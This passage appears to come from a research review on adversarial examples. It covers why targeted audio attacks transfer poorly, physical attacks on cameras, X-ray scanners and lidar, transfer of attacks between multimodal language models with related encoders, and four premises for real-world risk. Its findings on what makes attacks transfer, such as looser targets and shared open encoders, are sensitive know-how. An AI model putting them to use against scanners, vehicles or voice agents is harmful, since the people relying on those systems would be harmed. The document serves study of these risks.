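Salvatore and colleagues measured the variety among pictures that a network confidently puts in one class. Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class vary substantially along about 10 independent directions, but the pictures that an ordinary network accepted varied along about 3,060. Most of the accepted pictures look like noise. If the region that a network labels "cat" nearly fills the space of possible pictures, every picture of a dog lies close to it. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random picture to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions.

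Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, though the most robust still varied along about 250 directions. This is a correlation, and the same training may produce both robustness and smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues state that researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence, because it tested a surprising prediction and others have reproduced the result. All these tests used pictures or toy data, so applying their findings to X-rays and depth data relies on analogy.

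### Exact targets transfer badly

Researchers have tested the theory most directly on sound, where it has to explain why attacks fail to transfer. Olivier and Raj note that targeted attacks on older speech recognisers did not transfer even between models that differed only in their random starting point. Targeted attacks on images transfer better. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that image attacks built on several networks at once succeeded 40%, 24% and 11% of the time on three others.

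Olivier and colleagues suspected that the difference comes from how specific the target is. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, while English has about 10²⁶ sequences of five words. They first made the image task more specific by requiring a particular ranking of the top labels instead of only a particular first choice. With one label, over 30% of attacks transferred. With long rankings, the rate dropped close to 10%, the level of chance, although the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the known network.

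They then trained five small recognisers and tried a less exact attack, which only had to add the word "But" at the start of each transcript. On average 18% of these attacks transferred, whereas none did in earlier work that targeted full sentences. Their explanation is that an exact target depends on many features at once, and the second model has to share most of them. Speech can be understood from only part of its frequencies, so two recognisers may solve the same task with different features.

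*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) gives a simpler reason why audio attacks often fail to transfer between models: speech recognisers vary more in design than image models do. However, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports gradient-based audio attacks that did transfer.

As with speech, it was easier to hide a product or avoid face recognition than to cause one particular false reading. A smuggler, who only needs to hide an item, therefore has an easier task than a thief, who needs a locked phone to recognise them as its owner.

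### What the attacker can change, and what the sensor keeps

Attackers have the most options against cameras. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list physical attacks that use patches, stickers, clothing, projected light, light bulbs and sound. Against an X-ray scanner, paint is useless, and the attacker can vary only the shape, material and position of added objects. Under the linear explanation of adversarial examples, an attacker who can adjust fewer values has to change each one more, which may be one reason physical attacks are so often visible.

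A smaller search space can also help the attacker. Yang and colleagues' face pieces transferred better to other models when a face model limited their shapes, probably because this ruled out shapes that exploited quirks of the surrogate model.

Sensors also differ in how much of the perturbation they destroy. The X-ray scanner destroyed very little. A bag passes through a closed machine with no daylight or echoes, so the main uncertainty is where things lie inside the bag. Attacks are much harder in rooms, where daylight and echoes can interfere, and some structured-light scanners cancel constant extra light altogether.

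### Access, and parts that products share

An attacker can query a transcription service thousands of times, but can't do the same with a car, an airport scanner or a locked phone. To attack these products, the attacker needs a good substitute model, which is easier to find if the maker used openly available parts.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute the same function but encode their inputs differently. An altered input fools both equally, but an alteration made directly to one network's internal encoding usually has little effect when applied to the other. If the encodings have 512 numbers each and differ by a random rotation, the effect on the second network is on average about 3.5% as large, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

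Many newer models join an image or sound encoder to a language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on the language model more like a change to its internal representations than like ordinary input. If so, attacks should transfer between these models only when their encoders match closely. Two results fit this prediction. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks transferred well between models with related vision encoders and poorly between other models, even when these shared a language model. *SoundBreak* (2026) found that audio attacks succeeded up to 89.12% of the time on models that combine sound, video and text, but did not transfer to models with other designs. AudioHijack likewise worked best on commercial services that ran versions of the open models its makers had attacked.

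### Four premises

The argument that adversarial examples endanger systems beyond image classifiers needs four premises:

1. The weakness is general, so models that process sound, X-rays or depth have it too.
2. Attacks survive the sensor.
3. Products depend on the model, so the model's error becomes the product's error.
4. Someone gains by attacking in this way.

All four premises have to hold for the same system. A strong result on premise 2 for baggage screening and another on premise 3 for cars do not establish a risk in either setting.

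Every case is relevant to premise 1, and none contradicts it. Attackers who knew a model's internals found inputs that produced errors, whatever kind of data the model took.

The best support for premise 2 comes from the printed turtle, the cube that a lidar detector missed and the metal objects in the X-ray scanner. The attacks on speech recognition support it at close range, but much less across a room. The evidence from projected light on faces is thin.

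The vehicle experiments test premise 3 most directly, because they followed errors through tracking and braking. Published attacks on stop signs caused no violations in simulation at first, but redesigned ones caused many. Li and colleagues' survey of machines that act in the world treats perception as the innermost layer, from which errors spread to planning and action. Whether an error does spread depends on the product. The premise is most plausible for baggage lanes where staff view only the images that trigger an alarm, and for voice agents that call tools without asking the user, but it fails for a shop that also weighs its goods.

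Premise 4 has the least support. Fraudsters attack face checks, but with cruder methods. Smugglers have an obvious motive to defeat scanners, but they would need a substitute for the software, which vendors keep secret. It is hard to say who would profit from attacking cars. Voice agents come closest to meeting the premise, since one recording could reach many of them.
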